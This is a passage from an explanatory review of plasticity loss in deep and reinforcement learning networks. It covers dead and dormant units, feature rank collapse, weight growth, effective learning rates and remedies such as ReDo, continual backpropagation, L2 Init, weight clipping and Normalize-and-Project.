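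A ReLU unit is useful because it treats some inputs differently from others. Suppose a unit has a single input, $x$, between 0 and 1, and its sum is $0.5x - 0.2$. The sum is negative when $x$ is below 0.4, so the unit outputs zero for those inputs and a rising value for larger ones.

Training can shift this sum in either direction. If it lowers the constant from −0.2 to −0.6, the sum is negative for every $x$. The unit then always outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient, so it is called dead. It can recover only if its inputs change, for example because earlier layers are still learning.

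If the constant rises to 0.1 instead, the sum is always positive, and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. Lyle et al. (2024) call this a linearised or "zombie" unit. It still receives gradients, so a count of dead units does not include it. But it now computes a linear function, and feeding one linear function into another only gives a third linear function. A network with many such units can represent fewer functions than its size suggests.

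Lyle and colleagues found that units enter both states just after a change of task. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, reshuffled the labels and carried on from the same weights. Training then went through two phases:

1. **Erasing:** After the reshuffle, about nine in ten of the network's confident answers are wrong, so the gradients are very large. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to become less confident about every image. Early updates therefore tended to raise a unit's sum for all the training images at once, or to lower it for all of them. Large steps of this kind pushed many sums entirely above or below zero, and the number of dead units jumped.
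2. **Disentanglement:** Once its confidence has fallen, the network starts to fit the new labels. Different images now pull the weights in different directions, and some units recover. How far the network recovers depends on how many units can still pass gradients.

If this account is right, sudden changes should do more damage than gradual ones. Lyle and colleagues tested this with random labels for CIFAR-10, replacing between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels at a time while keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1 per cent at a time hardly affected later learning. Performance declined much faster at 10 per cent, and faster still at larger fractions.

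One remedy is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Its units cannot die completely, but their sums can still shift until the units are almost linear. Layer normalisation counters this shift by rescaling each layer's sums to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 just before the activation function. In Lyle and colleagues' tests, it helped networks learn later tasks and sped up learning within each task. Resetting dead units also helped with later tasks, but sometimes slowed learning within a task.

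### Dormant units

A unit can contribute almost nothing without being dead. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored each unit by comparing its average output with the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, $\tau$. Suppose a layer has four units with average outputs of 2.0, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average output. At a threshold of 0.025, the fourth unit is dormant but not dead, because it still responds to some inputs. At a threshold of zero, only dead units count as dormant.

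The score is relative, so it can miss a decline that affects a whole layer. If all four outputs shrank to a thousandth of their size, the scores would not change.

Using a threshold of zero, Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQN rose steadily as the agent learned Atari games. They traced the rise mainly to changing targets. In an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training, but when they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, the number jumped at each shuffle. The share also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, so the rise did not require new data. It fell when those agents were trained on fixed random targets.

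Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agent's score, so the agent was no longer using them. It might still have needed them to learn something new, which Sokar and colleagues tested separately. They took a DQN agent that had trained for 40 million frames of Demon Attack with one update per step, four times the usual number, and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. Its performance got worse during this training and its number of dormant units increased, while a fresh network trained on the same targets kept improving. The old network had therefore lost trainability relative to the fresh one, but the two may also have differed in ways other than their dormant units.

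### Recycling dormant units

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, resets only the dormant units. Every 1,000 training steps, it scores all the units on a batch of 64 stored examples and resets those below a threshold, which was 0.025 at DQN's default replay ratio and 0.1 in their other Atari tests. Each reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero. The zeros keep the new unit from changing the network's outputs, so the agent does not lose its skill as it does after an ordinary reset. Removing the old unit still changes the outputs slightly if it was not completely inactive.

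The tests of ReDo covered 17 Atari games, with five runs per game and 10 million frames per run. DQN's scores collapsed as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, but ReDo prevented the collapse and let the agent benefit from the extra updates. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo did better than either periodic resets of the last layer or a weight penalty. For the same number of updates, an agent with ReDo did almost as well after 2.5 million frames at a replay ratio of 1 as after 10 million at 0.25.

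Some simpler remedies helped less than ReDo. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced the number of dormant units and improved scores, but ReDo at the ordinary learning rate did better. Networks two or four times as wide had about the same share of dormant units and scored only slightly higher. Recycling random units, or the most active ones, instead of dormant ones made performance collapse.

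ReDo neither improved nor lowered SAC's performance on four simulated robots, while resets and weight penalties usually lowered it. Sokar and colleagues suspect that the networks were larger than those tasks needed. When they halved the network's width on the ant task, where a four-legged robot has to walk, ReDo raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472, but both averages were uncertain by several hundred points.

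The benefit also seems limited to trainability. In Lee and colleagues' warm-start experiments, giving dormant units new weights did not improve accuracy on held-out images.

### Replacing little-used units continually

Dohare and colleagues tracked dead units over hundreds of tasks in a network with three inner layers of 2,000 units. Each task used the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits with their pixels rearranged in a new order, and the network processed every image once. At the start of each task, they ran 2,000 random images through the network and counted the units that output zero for all of them.

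Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily, while the number of dead units grew. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25 per cent of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Adam did much worse, with about 60 per cent dead early in training and a catastrophic loss of plasticity. Dead units did not fully explain plasticity loss, however, because dropout made it worse even though the share of dead units, the size of the weights and the feature rank were all similar to those in ordinary training.

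A harder test used two-class tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, reports that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no inner layers.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus a slow, steady replacement of the least useful units. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, or utility:

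$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_{k}|w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's current output, $w_{ik}$ is its outgoing weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta$, set to 0.99, makes the estimate change slowly. A unit that outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A dead unit contributes 0 whatever its outgoing weights, so its utility shrinks towards zero and it soon becomes a candidate for replacement.

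After every update, the method adds a tiny fraction of the number of units in each layer to that layer's running total. When the total passes one, the method replaces the layer's lowest-utility unit with a new one that has random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as in ReDo. The new unit's utility also starts at zero, so the method protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one experiment, the fraction was 0.00001 and the last layer had 512 units, so the method replaced one of them about every 200 updates.

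With continual backpropagation, a network did better on its 5,000th ImageNet task than on its first, and it had almost no dead units on the rearranged digits. Dohare and colleagues also trained an 18-layer classifier on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, adding five at a time and keeping the old classes in the training data. By the end, the ordinary network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the classes, and continual backpropagation eliminated this gap. To guard against ordinary overfitting, they returned the network to its best weights, judged on held-out images, before adding each group of classes. The order of the classes did not affect their final accuracy, so the first classes had no advantage like that of early words in the age-of-acquisition experiments.

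Reinforcement learning gave similar results. On an ant task that never changed, a PPO agent improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Most of its units had become dormant. An agent with continual backpropagation and a slight weight penalty kept improving for all 50 million steps.

### Inactive units in newer networks

A unit with a small output can still be learning. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined BRO, a newer agent that uses normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. On a task in which a simulated dog has to walk, ReDo missed many units that received very little gradient and reset many that were still receiving a lot.

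Liu and colleagues give three reasons why a unit's average output can be a poor measure of whether it can still learn. Where several branches of a network merge, the combined output hides what each branch contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, a unit can output almost nothing and still learn. Normalisation rescales a whole layer, so a unit's output afterwards depends partly on the other units in the layer. They therefore keep the form of the dormancy score but replace each unit's average output with the average size of its gradient. Resetting units by this score worked as well as ReDo on simple networks and better on newer ones.

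*Stagnant Neuron* (2026), a study of agents that learn in teams, also found that the dormancy score was not the best way to choose which units to reset. Two existing reset methods worked better with the paper's own criterion, and the paper's new method worked worse with dormancy. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) combines the share of dormant units with the share of linearised ones, because the two scores capture different faults.

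The share of dormant units can also depend on a network's design. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this share rose in the critics of large agents with fully connected networks, and their gradients collapsed late in training. Large networks with many connections removed largely avoided both problems.

### Feature rank

Every unit in a layer can be active and the layer can still be of little use, because the units may all respond in nearly the same way. Feature rank measures this. It starts from a matrix, $\Phi$, that has a row for each input and a column for each unit in the last inner layer. As in the analysis by Igl and colleagues, each singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, corresponds to one direction in which the features vary. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization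 Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the rank as the smallest number of directions that account for nearly all of their total:

$$\text{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}$$

They set $\delta$ to 0.01, so the singular values of the chosen directions must make up at least 99 per cent of the total. If the singular values are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the first three make up only 95 per cent, so all four are needed and the rank is 4. If they are 199, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first alone makes up 99.5 per cent, so the rank is 1.

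Low feature rank can limit learning because the last layer can only combine the features it receives. If two game states produce almost the same features, the layer cannot easily give them very different values. Low rank is not harmful in itself, and in ordinary training it often goes with good generalisation. Dohare and colleagues argue that it becomes a handicap when the task changes, because a network that has discarded most feature directions has few left to use for the new task.

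Kumar and colleagues measured feature rank in agents trained on fixed sets of recorded experience. After an initial period of learning, the rank fell steeply, and on Atari the agents still used only 20 to 100 of 512 directions. Performance generally fell as the rank did. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the collapse. In agents that collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall sooner.

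To check whether the lost directions mattered, they also fitted a new last layer to the agent's features in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values exactly. As the rank fell, even the best last layer became less accurate, until it could not reproduce the correct values at all.

### Why suspicion fell on bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues attribute the rank collapse to bootstrapping. The rank still fell when the agent only estimated the values of a fixed policy, so policy improvement was not the cause. In the grid world, it fell even when they reinitialized the network before each round of fitting. Reinitializing removed any features or dead units left from earlier training, so the damage must have come from the targets, which the previous network had produced. When they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns, the rank did not collapse.

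Their explanation is that gradient descent favours solutions with few strong directions, and bootstrapping repeats this preference in every round. In one of their simplified models, the value estimates after $k$ rounds depend on the matrix

$$M_k = I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1}$$

which turns rewards into values. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and $S$ combines the discount factor, the moves between states and the smoothing effect of gradient descent. Suppose that $S$ multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.5. After one round, $M_k$ gives both a weight of 1. After two rounds the weights are 1.9 and 1.5, and after many rounds they approach 10 and 2. The stronger direction increasingly dominates, which lowers the rank. The ratio levels off at five to one in this example, so the model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

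In a second model, a network without activation functions, large singular values grow faster than small ones within each round. New information from the rewards can raise the rank again, but this effect disappears as the targets approach the current estimates, so an agent could lose rank when its value estimates are nearly right.

To counter the collapse, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. When DQN was trained on recorded data, the penalty improved its performance in all 16 games they tested, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median score of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, by 20.6 per cent but lowered DQN's by 11.5 per cent. They say the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

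Networks can also lose useful feature directions without bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained networks on fixed random targets plus a constant. The larger the constant, the worse they later fitted new targets. The networks' features came to vary mostly along one direction, which encoded the constant, much like the direction with singular value 199 above. An agent that keeps improving faces a similar problem because its value estimates keep rising.

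The link between rank and performance is also looser than these results suggest. Klein and colleagues report that, in a large study of agents trained on recorded data, the link depended on the learning rate and activation function, and only a collapse to a very low rank reliably identified failing agents. The study also found a strong correlation between low rank and dead units, but it is still unclear which causes the other. When Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on Demon Attack, it raised the rank only from 449 to 471. The networks that Igl and colleagues damaged with poor early data used more directions than healthy ones.

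### Capacity loss

Rank and dormancy describe a network's current state. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured how well it could learn something new. Their measure of capacity is the average error that remains after a fixed amount of training on random targets:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

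Here $f$ is a random target function, and $g_{\theta'}$ is the network after training on $f$ from its current weights. A higher $C$ means a lower capacity, and capacity loss is a rise in $C$ during training.

They first trained networks on 30 random functions in a row, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks fitted each new function worse than the last, while networks with about a million weights improved, so capacity loss depends on how large a network is for its task. They then saved copies of three Atari agents during training and gave each copy 50,000 steps to fit random targets on states from its own replay buffer. In most games, later copies fitted the targets modestly worse than earlier ones.

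The loss was most severe in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. If almost every target is zero, a network can fit them by shrinking all its features towards zero. Kumar and colleagues' rank can miss this shrinkage because it depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney therefore count the singular values above a fixed threshold, after adjusting for the number of states. For example, singular values of 0.005, 0.003, 0.0015 and 0.0005 give a rank of 4 by Kumar and colleagues' formula, but a count of zero with a threshold of 0.01.

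In games where Rainbow scored below human level, agents with a low count all scored less than half the human average, while those with a high count tended to do better. On a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one agent made no progress until its features recovered from a collapse. A high count did not guarantee success, since an agent can also fail because of poor exploration or unstable updates.

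Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularisation (InFeR), keeps some of the network's original abilities alive. It adds ten extra outputs to the last inner layer and penalises the network when they drift from a hundred times their values at the start of training:

$$L_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - 100\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $g_i$ is the $i$th extra output, $\theta$ the current weights and $\theta_0$ the initial weights. InFeR improved Rainbow on average over 57 Atari games, mostly in games where Rainbow had scored well below human level. In Montezuma's Revenge, a Double DQN agent that had never scored a point began to score without more sophisticated exploration, so its network had been part of the problem, along with its failure to find rewards.

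Lyle, Rowland and Dabney tested whether InFeR's extra outputs helped simply by giving the last layer useful random features. They attached the features of an untrained network to an ordinary agent, which did no better than before, so InFeR must have changed how the earlier layers learned. InFeR also slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond, probably by leaving too little of the network free to adapt. Doubling the width of the last inner layer narrowed the gap with the ordinary agent in those games, and in some cases reversed it.

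## How does the growth of weights limit learning?

A network usually starts with small random weights, which tend to grow during training. The weight norm measures their overall size as the square root of the sum of their squares, so weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues trained several kinds of network for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 images with random labels that kept changing. In every kind, larger weights accompanied plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues recorded steady weight growth in their PPO agent on the ant task, even when the task never changed.

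### Why weights grow

Most training steps make a network's weight vector longer. For example, if a vector of length 10 takes a step of length 1 at a right angle to itself, its new length is √101, or about 10.05, by Pythagoras. After 100 such steps, its length is √200, or about 14.1. In a network with many weights, a noisy step is almost always close to a right angle, and the loss itself does little to pull the weights back towards zero. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (Van Laarhoven, 2017) attributes the growth largely to this noise in the gradients.

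Weight updates stay large when the training targets keep changing. On fixed data, errors and gradients shrink as the network fits its examples, but each new task makes them grow again. Adam can make the first updates after a change especially large, because it divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which still reflects the small gradients from the end of the old task. Klein and colleagues report that Juliani and Ash linked changing data to rising weight norms in a study of PPO agents.

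Weights can also grow at different rates in different layers. Lyle and colleagues showed this with a small network whose targets moved up and down in a slow wave. When this happens, updates to different layers have unequal effects on the output, which can make the next task harder to learn.

### Curvature, saturation and parallel gradients

Large weights can make the loss curve more sharply. For example, a network with an input of 1 and two weights in a row has output $w_2 w_1$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_2 w_1 - y)^2$, where $y$ is the target. The curvature along $w_1$ is the second derivative, $w_2^2$. Gradient descent on $w_1$ is stable only if the learning rate times the curvature is below 2. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $w_2 = 10$, this product is 1 and training works. With $w_2 = 20$, it is 4, and each step triples the distance from the best value of $w_1$.

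In their random-label experiments, Lyle and colleagues found that the weight norm and the sharpness of the loss tended to rise together. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) gives this as an example of how training itself can cause plasticity loss.

Large weights can also saturate units by pushing them towards the flat ends of their activation functions, as in the early networks with sigmoid units. A tanh unit's output lies between −1 and 1, and its slope is 1 minus the square of that output. If the unit's weighted inputs sum to 0.5, the slope is about 0.79. If the incoming weights grow tenfold, the sum becomes 5 and the slope falls to about 0.0002. The attention heads of language models divide a fixed total of attention among the words in a text, and they can saturate in a similar way by giving nearly all of it to one word. ReLU units have no upper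 limit on their output, but they can die or become linear.

Saturation can also stop the weights from growing, because weights that receive no gradient stop changing. Lyle and colleagues saw this in networks without normalisation, whose weights grew quickly and then levelled off. The most damaged network may therefore not have the largest weights, so it is harder to judge the effect of weight growth from the final norm alone.

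A third problem is that the gradients for different inputs may become nearly parallel. The empirical neural tangent kernel measures this. For two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, it is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

where $f$ is the network's output. The larger this number, the more a step that changes the output for $x$ also changes the output for $x'$. Suppose that the gradients for two inputs are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Each has a product of 101 with itself and 99 with the other. Training can then change the sum of the two outputs 100 times as fast as their difference. The network easily raises or lowers both outputs together, but it is slow to learn that they should differ.

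Klein and colleagues list nearly parallel gradients as a possible effect of weight growth. But Lyle and colleagues found similar patterns in networks with quite different histories, including one trained for only a few hundred steps on targets with a large mean and one with many dead units. Several kinds of damage therefore seem able to produce such gradients, so finding them does not show that weight growth is the cause.

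### The effective learning rate

In a network with layer normalisation, large weights can slow learning without making it unstable. If all of a layer's weights double, its sums double too, and the normalisation cancels the change. The output depends on the direction of the weights but not on their length. For any positive number $c$,

$$f(c\,\theta) = f(\theta)$$

Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $c\,\nabla f(c\,\theta) = \nabla f(\theta)$, and therefore

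$$\nabla f(c\,\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta)$$

Weights that are ten times larger receive gradients that are ten times smaller. Since only the direction of the weights matters, a step's effect depends on its length relative to theirs. A plain gradient step is ten times shorter and the weights are ten times longer, so the relative step is a hundred times smaller. Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so its step keeps roughly the same length and is only ten times smaller relative to the weights. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the effective learning rates are

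$$\eta_{\text{plain}} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}, \qquad \eta_{\text{Adam}} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The example in the table uses a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of length 1 when the weight norm is 1.

| Weight norm | Gradient length | Plain step, relative to the weights | Adam-type step, relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

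Van Laarhoven derived both rates in 2017, and Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, applied them to plasticity loss. They add that the gradient in such a network is always at a right angle to the weights, because moving along the arrow changes nothing. Plain gradient steps therefore always make the weights longer. If the steps have a fixed length, the squared norm grows in proportion to their number. (An appendix to the paper gives this rate for the norm itself, which would make the effective learning rate fall too fast.)

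A falling learning rate often helps on a single task, and many training schedules lower it deliberately. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that unrestrained weight growth cut a normalised network's effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. When new tasks keep arriving, the rate can become tiny while the network still has much to learn. Lyle and colleagues found in 2025 that raising it again can restore feature learning.

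Klein and colleagues instead say that the gradient grows with the weights and makes training unstable. This is true of networks without normalisation. Multiplying all the weights of a simple $L$-layer ReLU network by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, and so its gradient by $c^{L-1}$. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network makes the gradient four times larger. With normalisation, the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. The curvature shrinks too, by the square of the norm according to van Laarhoven's calculation, so the two-weight example above does not apply to normalised layers.

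In their paper on normalisation, Lyle and colleagues trained two versions of a small image network on random labels, which they redrew 500 times. As the weights grew, the gradients of the outputs rose to unstable values in the network without normalisation and fell sharply in the one with layer normalisation. Both networks got worse at later tasks. Returning the normalised network's weights to their initial norm after every task leaves its outputs unchanged, and it kept the network learning as well as a fresh one. The researchers regard the slow learning caused by small gradients as the lesser problem, because a network recovers from it more easily than from exploding gradients.

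### Targets with a large mean

Some targets make weights and features grow even when the data never change. In *Disentangling*, Lyle and colleagues isolated this effect by training networks on random targets plus a constant, which one feature direction came to encode. The random part was the same kind of high-frequency sine as in their plasticity test, and the constant was 0, 8, 16 or 32. (Lyle and colleagues describe the images as handwritten digits in the main text but as CIFAR-10 in the appendix.) A larger constant harmed later learning whether the new targets had the same constant or none.

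The final layer of a network has a bias, a number that it adds to the output whatever the input. The network could have represented the constant by raising this bias, but the bias did not grow consistently with the constant, and the features grew instead. For 128 sampled pictures, the largest singular value of the features rose from about a thousand with no constant to about a hundred million with a constant of 100. Layer normalisation limited this growth, but the other singular values still shrank relative to the largest. Targets that were large but centred on zero did not have the same effect on later learning, so the problem was the mean of the targets rather than their size.

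Squared error helps explain why the weights grow. Its gradient is proportional to the error, so the gradient is about a hundred times larger when a network outputs about 0 for a target of 100 than when it misses by 1. Klein and colleagues suggest that such large errors may make the weight norm grow rapidly.

Agents that learn value functions face such targets as they improve. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns an average reward of 0.1 per step has values of about 10, and one that earns 1 per step has values of about 100. The differences between actions can remain small. Lyle and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which a DQN agent classifies pictures and receives a reward of 1 for each right answer. The next picture is random, so the answer does not affect later pictures. The correct value is 100 for the right answer and 99 for every wrong one, and the agent has to learn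 a difference of 1 on top of a constant of 99.

In this task, the agent lost plasticity even with layer normalisation. Lyle and colleagues replaced squared error with a classification loss. The network spread probability over a grid of whole numbers, so a target of 99.3 became a probability of 0.7 on 99 and 0.3 on 100. This appeared to remove the problem completely. With a discount factor of zero, however, the network trained with the classification loss became so confident that the loss jumped suddenly on a new task. Mixing a little uniform probability into the targets reduced the jump.

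### Penalties on large weights

The simplest way to control the weights is L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero. In Dohare and colleagues' two-class ImageNet tasks, a network with this penalty kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty also largely preserved plasticity in a PPO agent that had to relearn how to walk each time the friction of the floor changed. When the friction stayed constant, the penalty reduced the decline in performance but made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

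In a normalised layer, an L2 penalty on the weights mainly raises the effective learning rate. It cannot make the network's function simpler, because the size of the weights does not affect that function. Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation combined with a small L2 penalty prevented nearly all plasticity loss in their image classification tasks. The penalty did not help on Atari games. In Seaquest, their agent's weights grew only modestly, to a level several orders of magnitude below the one that had harmed the classifiers.

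Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, pull the weights towards their initial values instead:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the initial weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the training loss hardly depends on a weight, the penalty gradually returns that weight to near its initial value, much like a reset. They compared this method, L2 Init, with ordinary L2 and several others on five series of image tasks. With Adam, ordinary L2 prevented plasticity loss on two series, one with rearranged pixels and one with pairs of ImageNet classes. It left a large plasticity loss on the other three, two with random labels and one that alternated between hard and easy tasks. L2 Init maintained plasticity on all five.

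Both penalties kept the weights small, so small weights alone cannot explain the difference. Feature rank was higher with L2 Init, which may have helped. Continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing little-used units, performed well despite surprisingly large weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found that average weight size did not fully account for plasticity loss in their language models.

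The particular starting values also matter. When the researchers pulled the weights towards freshly drawn random values at every step, the network performed much worse.

### Limits on the size of weights

Weight clipping sets a hard limit on weights instead of a constant pull. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) draw each layer's initial weights from a range of $-s$ to $s$. After every update, they reset any weight outside $-\kappa s$ to $\kappa s$ to the nearest limit. In a layer with 100 inputs, $s$ might be 0.1, so with $\kappa = 2$ a weight that reaches 0.27 becomes 0.2, while a weight of 0.15 doesn't change.

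They argue that clipping leaves useful weights alone, whereas a penalty pulls on all of them. Their evidence comes from tasks in which the network sees one image at a time and the class labels are shuffled every 2,500 images. Features learned before a shuffle remain useful afterward, so a network can keep building on them. Both L2 Init and shrink-and-perturb maintained accuracy, but only networks with clipping kept improving.

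Clipping also helped with generalisation. In a repeat of the warm-start experiment, clipping the weights once, after training on the first half of the data, removed the gap in test accuracy. With clipping, PPO agents that would otherwise have collapsed kept improving during long training on simulated robots, and they had smaller weights and fewer saturated units. On several Atari games, DQN and Rainbow did poorly with one update per step, ten times the default in the software used, and clipping greatly improved both. Smaller weights affect curvature, saturation and the effective learning rate together, so these results do not show which of those effects produced the gains.

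Normalize-and-Project, the method in the paper on normalisation, targets the effective learning rate directly. It has two parts:

1. Add layer normalisation before every activation function. This also gives dead ReLU units a small gradient, because a unit's sum affects how the layer rescales the others, and an optimiser such as Adam can turn that small gradient into a useful step.
2. At regular intervals, multiply each layer's weights by whatever number returns them to their initial norm. In Rainbow agents, doing this after every step or every 1,000 steps gave nearly identical results.

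Lyle and colleagues tested Normalize-and-Project on 200 rounds of changing random labels. It improved almost every other method they combined it with and made the differences between those methods much smaller. It made little difference on ordinary image classification, with 77.26 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against 77.08 for the usual network. They also trained Rainbow on ten Atari games in sequence, for 20 million frames each, then repeated the sequence. On the second round, agents with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as fresh networks, while the standard agent did poorly on every game. All the agents restarted their optimiser and learning rate schedule at each change of game.

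When Rainbow trained on a single game, however, it often performed worse with a constant effective learning rate than when its weights were allowed to grow. Lyle and colleagues suggest that some parts of a value function can be learned only with small steps, and that weight growth had been making the steps smaller. This would also explain why weight penalties often harm such agents. When they steadily lowered the learning rate from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, Rainbow with Normalize-and-Project outperformed the other versions of Rainbow across 57 games.

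Agents for simulated robots now use similar limits. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* reports that weight norms grew rapidly as the number of updates per step rose, so its agent rescales the weights of its first two layers to a norm of 1 after every update. The agent in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* rescales each weight vector to a norm of 1 after every update.

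Even if the norm of the weights stays fixed, a layer can come to stretch its input much more in some directions than in others. The singular values of its weight matrix measure the stretch in each direction. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) found in *SingularClip* that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially during random-label training, in every layer except the last. When a gradient passes back through a layer, each part of it is multiplied by the singular value for its direction. If a new task needs a direction with a singular value of 0.01, the earlier layers receive only a hundredth of that part of the gradient.

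To separate the effect of having few large singular values from the effect of weight size, they initialized networks with the same overall norm but different numbers of large singular values, and made the rest tiny. The fewer large values a network had, the more steps it needed to fit handwritten digits. Their remedy, SingularClip, periodically clips every singular value to a range such as 0.5 to 2. The lower limit stops directions from fading, and the upper limit stops the weights from growing. Methods that control only the largest singular value did not prevent this kind of plasticity loss.

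## Do these measured changes cause plasticity loss?

A network that has lost plasticity often has several of these faults at once: large weights, inactive units and features that vary in few directions. Finding one of them doesn't show that it caused the plasticity loss. If a fault is a cause, its severity should predict how badly networks learn across many tasks and designs, and changing that fault alone should change how well they learn. But it is difficult to change one fault alone. Shrinking the weights, for example, also changes the curvature of the loss function and the effective learning rate. Plasticity injection, a test by Nikishin and colleagues that gives the network a fresh head, removes all the faults in the head at once, so it can show that a network has lost plasticity but not why.

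In a 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues isolated a cause in one narrow case. In their random-label experiment, most of the network's units died under Adam's default settings. Adam divides an average of recent gradients by a term based on an average of their squares. The average of squares adapts far more slowly, so Adam's steps became too large just after the labels changed. Suppose a weight's gradient jumps from 0.01 to 1 when the labels change. The next step is about three times the usual length, and the twelfth is more than six times. When Lyle and colleagues made the average of squares adapt faster and enlarged a small constant in the divisor, changing nothing else, the network avoided the catastrophic failure. But networks also lose plasticity when training is stable enough to keep their units alive, so this cannot be the general cause.

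### A test across 128 agents

In the same paper, Lyle and colleagues tested whether any of the usual indicators could explain plasticity loss in general. They reasoned that a real cause should correlate consistently with plasticity when other conditions change, so they trained 128 DQN agents, varying the task, the input images, the optimiser and the random seed.

The tasks were versions of the game in which an agent earns a reward for naming the class of a picture, either a handwritten digit or a CIFAR-10 image. The right answers were the true labels in one version and random labels in another. In both, the agent's answers did not affect which picture came next, so its data changed mainly through the bootstrapped targets. In a third version, a right answer led to a picture from the next class, and rewards were rare because the agent earned one only for correctly naming pictures from the last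 of the ten classes.

The researchers measured plasticity every 5,000 steps with their random-target test, using ten random functions each time. They centred the targets on the network's current average output because a fresh network, whose outputs start near zero, would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over an agent that had learned large values.

Lyle and colleagues concluded that none of four indicators could be the cause of plasticity loss, because none correlated with it consistently. Larger weights were associated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on handwritten digits. The correlation between weight-matrix rank and plasticity loss also changed sign depending on the type of image. For feature rank and the share of inactive units, the sign depended on the rewards. Correlations with the expected sign were weak, and in many of the problems there was no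 correlation.

The study varied the conditions around each indicator, but not the indicator itself. It is therefore good evidence that a researcher can't infer a network's plasticity from its weight norm or number of dead units, but weaker evidence that large weights or dead units never do harm.

### Curvature as a replacement

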